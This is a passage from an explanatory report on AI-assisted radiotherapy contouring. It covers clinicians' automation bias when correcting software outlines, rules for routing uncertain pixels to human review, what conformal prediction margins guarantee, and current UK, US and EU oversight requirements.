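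The physicians' corrections also left part of the dose error. With a 3 mm safety margin, 38% of the small areas would have received less than 95% of the intended effective dose if planners had used the algorithm with the largest errors. The physicians' combined corrections lowered this to 23%. These areas were only a small part of the target, and the researchers had selected them because the algorithms disagreed there. The algorithms also moved an earlier target outline onto the new scan instead of segmenting the target directly, so the 70% may not apply to a segmentation network's mistakes.

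Automated outlines can also make clinicians agree more without making them more accurate. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) compared two oncologists' manual outlines with their corrections of commercial software's outlines. The Dice score between the oncologists' targets rose from 0.78 when they drew them manually to 0.89 when they corrected the software's outlines. However, the corrected outlines of the target and rectum were generally no closer to an expert panel's outlines than the manual ones were. Agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they have removed the software's errors.

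Automation bias can be much stronger when the software suggests a single answer instead of an outline. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Most clinical systems make mistakes less often, which could make reviewers less alert to them.

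### Judging uncertainty by the decision it supports

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* argues that researchers should judge an uncertainty map by the decisions it leads to. Calibration alone doesn't determine which voxels someone should check. For example, temperature scaling can improve a two-class network's calibration without changing how it ranks voxels by uncertainty.

The paper tests this on photographs of the retina, where a network outlines blood vessels. It compares dropout with test-time augmentation and applies several rules for sending uncertain pixels to a human. One rule uses the same threshold for every image, and another sends the most uncertain quarter of each image. A third multiplies a pixel's uncertainty $u$ by a factor that is highest when its vessel probability $p$ is close to 0.5:

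$$s = u\,(1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|)$$

| Uncertainty from | Rule | Pixels sent to a human | Error rate on the other pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Same threshold | 33.4% | 4.8% |
| Dropout | Most uncertain quarter | 25.0% | 3.8% |
| Dropout | Weighted by probability | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Augmentation | Same threshold | 13.2% | 2.9% |
| Augmentation | Most uncertain quarter | 25.0% | 1.3% |
| Augmentation | Weighted by probability | 12.1% | 2.9% |

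Before any review, the error rate was 6.6% with dropout and 6.4% with augmentation. With the same dropout map, the weighted rule sent a third as many pixels for review as the single threshold did and left fewer errors. Comparing only the uncertainty maps would not have shown this difference.

The weighted rule is a poor choice for unfamiliar objects, though. A stent voxel with a liver probability of 0.99 has a factor of 0.02, while a border voxel with a probability of 0.55 has a factor of 0.9, so the stent voxel would need 45 times as much uncertainty as the border voxel to get the same score. The rule works on retinal vessels because many errors there are at borders and thin vessel tips.

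The paper also reports tests of the retinal network on two collections from other sources. The network's Dice score fell by 6.5 points, but its uncertainty still ranked wrong pixels above correct ones with an AUROC above 0.83. This result is encouraging for changes in camera or patient group, but the tests did not include unfamiliar objects.

The error rates in the table cover only the pixels that no human reviews. They exclude mistakes that remain after review, which the bladder study suggests could be substantial. A full test of a decision rule would measure errors in the final outline after a clinician has worked on it.

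### What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a margin around new predictions, with a guarantee of how often the margin will be wide enough. *Understanding and leveraging uncertainties in autosegmentation for radiotherapy* (Korreman and Ren, 2025) lists it among the methods for estimating uncertainty. Conformal prediction works with any network, even one whose softmax probabilities aren't calibrated.

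Suppose a hospital has expert outlines for 99 liver scans that the network did not train on. For each scan, staff measure how far they would have to expand the network's outline for it to contain the whole liver. They sort these 99 distances from smallest to largest. For $n$ scans and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the margin is the distance at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th distance. If that distance is 6 mm, the software expands every new outline by 6 mm, and the result will contain the whole liver at least 90% of the time.

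If the new scan comes from the same source as the other 99, the distance it needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so that distance has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any network, but a poor one will need a margin too wide to be useful.

The argument fails when the new scan comes from a different source. If none of the 99 scans had a stent and scans with stents need a margin of 15 mm, a new scan with a stent will always rank last, and the 6 mm margin will always be too small. Giving more weight to the calibration scans that most resemble the new patients can correct for some shifts, but it can't help when no calibration scan contains the unfamiliar object.

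Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across patients. If 5% of patients have stents and the margin is always too small for them, a hospital can still meet a 90% coverage target as long as coverage is about 95% for everyone else. Including stents in the calibration set therefore doesn't guarantee protection for patients who have them. The hospital would need a separate margin for those patients, and enough examples to calculate it.

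### What regulators and professional bodies require

The main safeguard in current rules is human review. In England, the health guidance body NICE allows the National Health Service to use nine contouring products while researchers collect more evidence. Its *Artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* requires a healthcare professional to review the contours. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared online adaptive radiotherapy systems as assistive tools. Guberina and colleagues explain that qualified clinicians must approve the outlines, and both a physician and a medical physicist must approve the new plan. The FDA also lets manufacturers include planned model updates, and a protocol for testing them, in their original application. Those tests would not necessarily show whether a hospital's own alarm threshold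 still works after an update.

The Royal College of Radiologists gives more detailed advice for the United Kingdom. It holds the person who approves an outline responsible for its use and asks them to check every structure on every slice in three planes. Before adopting a system, a department should ideally test it on at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol, including difficult ones such as patients with metal implants. The department should then define which patients the system is suitable for. At the failure rate seen in the internal liver test, 20 ordinary cases would contain no failures about half the time. The College recognises that such tests can miss rare errors and relies on daily review to catch them.

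It also asks departments to monitor for declining performance and automation bias. Tracking how much clinicians edit is not enough to tell the two apart. Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025) followed 1,255 patients in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation*, and the mean surface Dice score in their audit of edits rose from 0.87. A rise can mean that the software has improved or that clinicians have become more willing to accept its mistakes. Planting known errors in a few outlines would help distinguish these explanations.

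The guidance doesn't require software to display its uncertainty, but it suggests doing so to reduce automation bias. However, oncologists in the prostate study became less likely to edit areas that the map marked as certain. Korreman and Ren also warn that too many uncertainty displays can overwhelm clinicians. They ask who is responsible when a clinician overlooks a warning or the software fails to give one, and whether hospitals should keep the maps in the medical record.

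The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers. The law firm Cuatrecasas confirms both dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Contouring software is a medical device, so the 2028 date applies if the software counts as high-risk.

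The postponed requirements include human oversight, and the Act says that the people overseeing an AI system should be able to stay aware of automation bias. The CADE Project explains in *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* that the European Commission may limit some requirements where medical device law already has similar rules for AI. Hospitals therefore can't yet be sure which duties will come from the AI Act and which from device law.

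Professional guidance in the United States is also still developing. ASTROnews' *Spring Issue, Vol 29, No. 2* (2026) reports that the American Society for Radiation Oncology has asked a task force for practical recommendations on testing AI tools before use and monitoring them afterwards.
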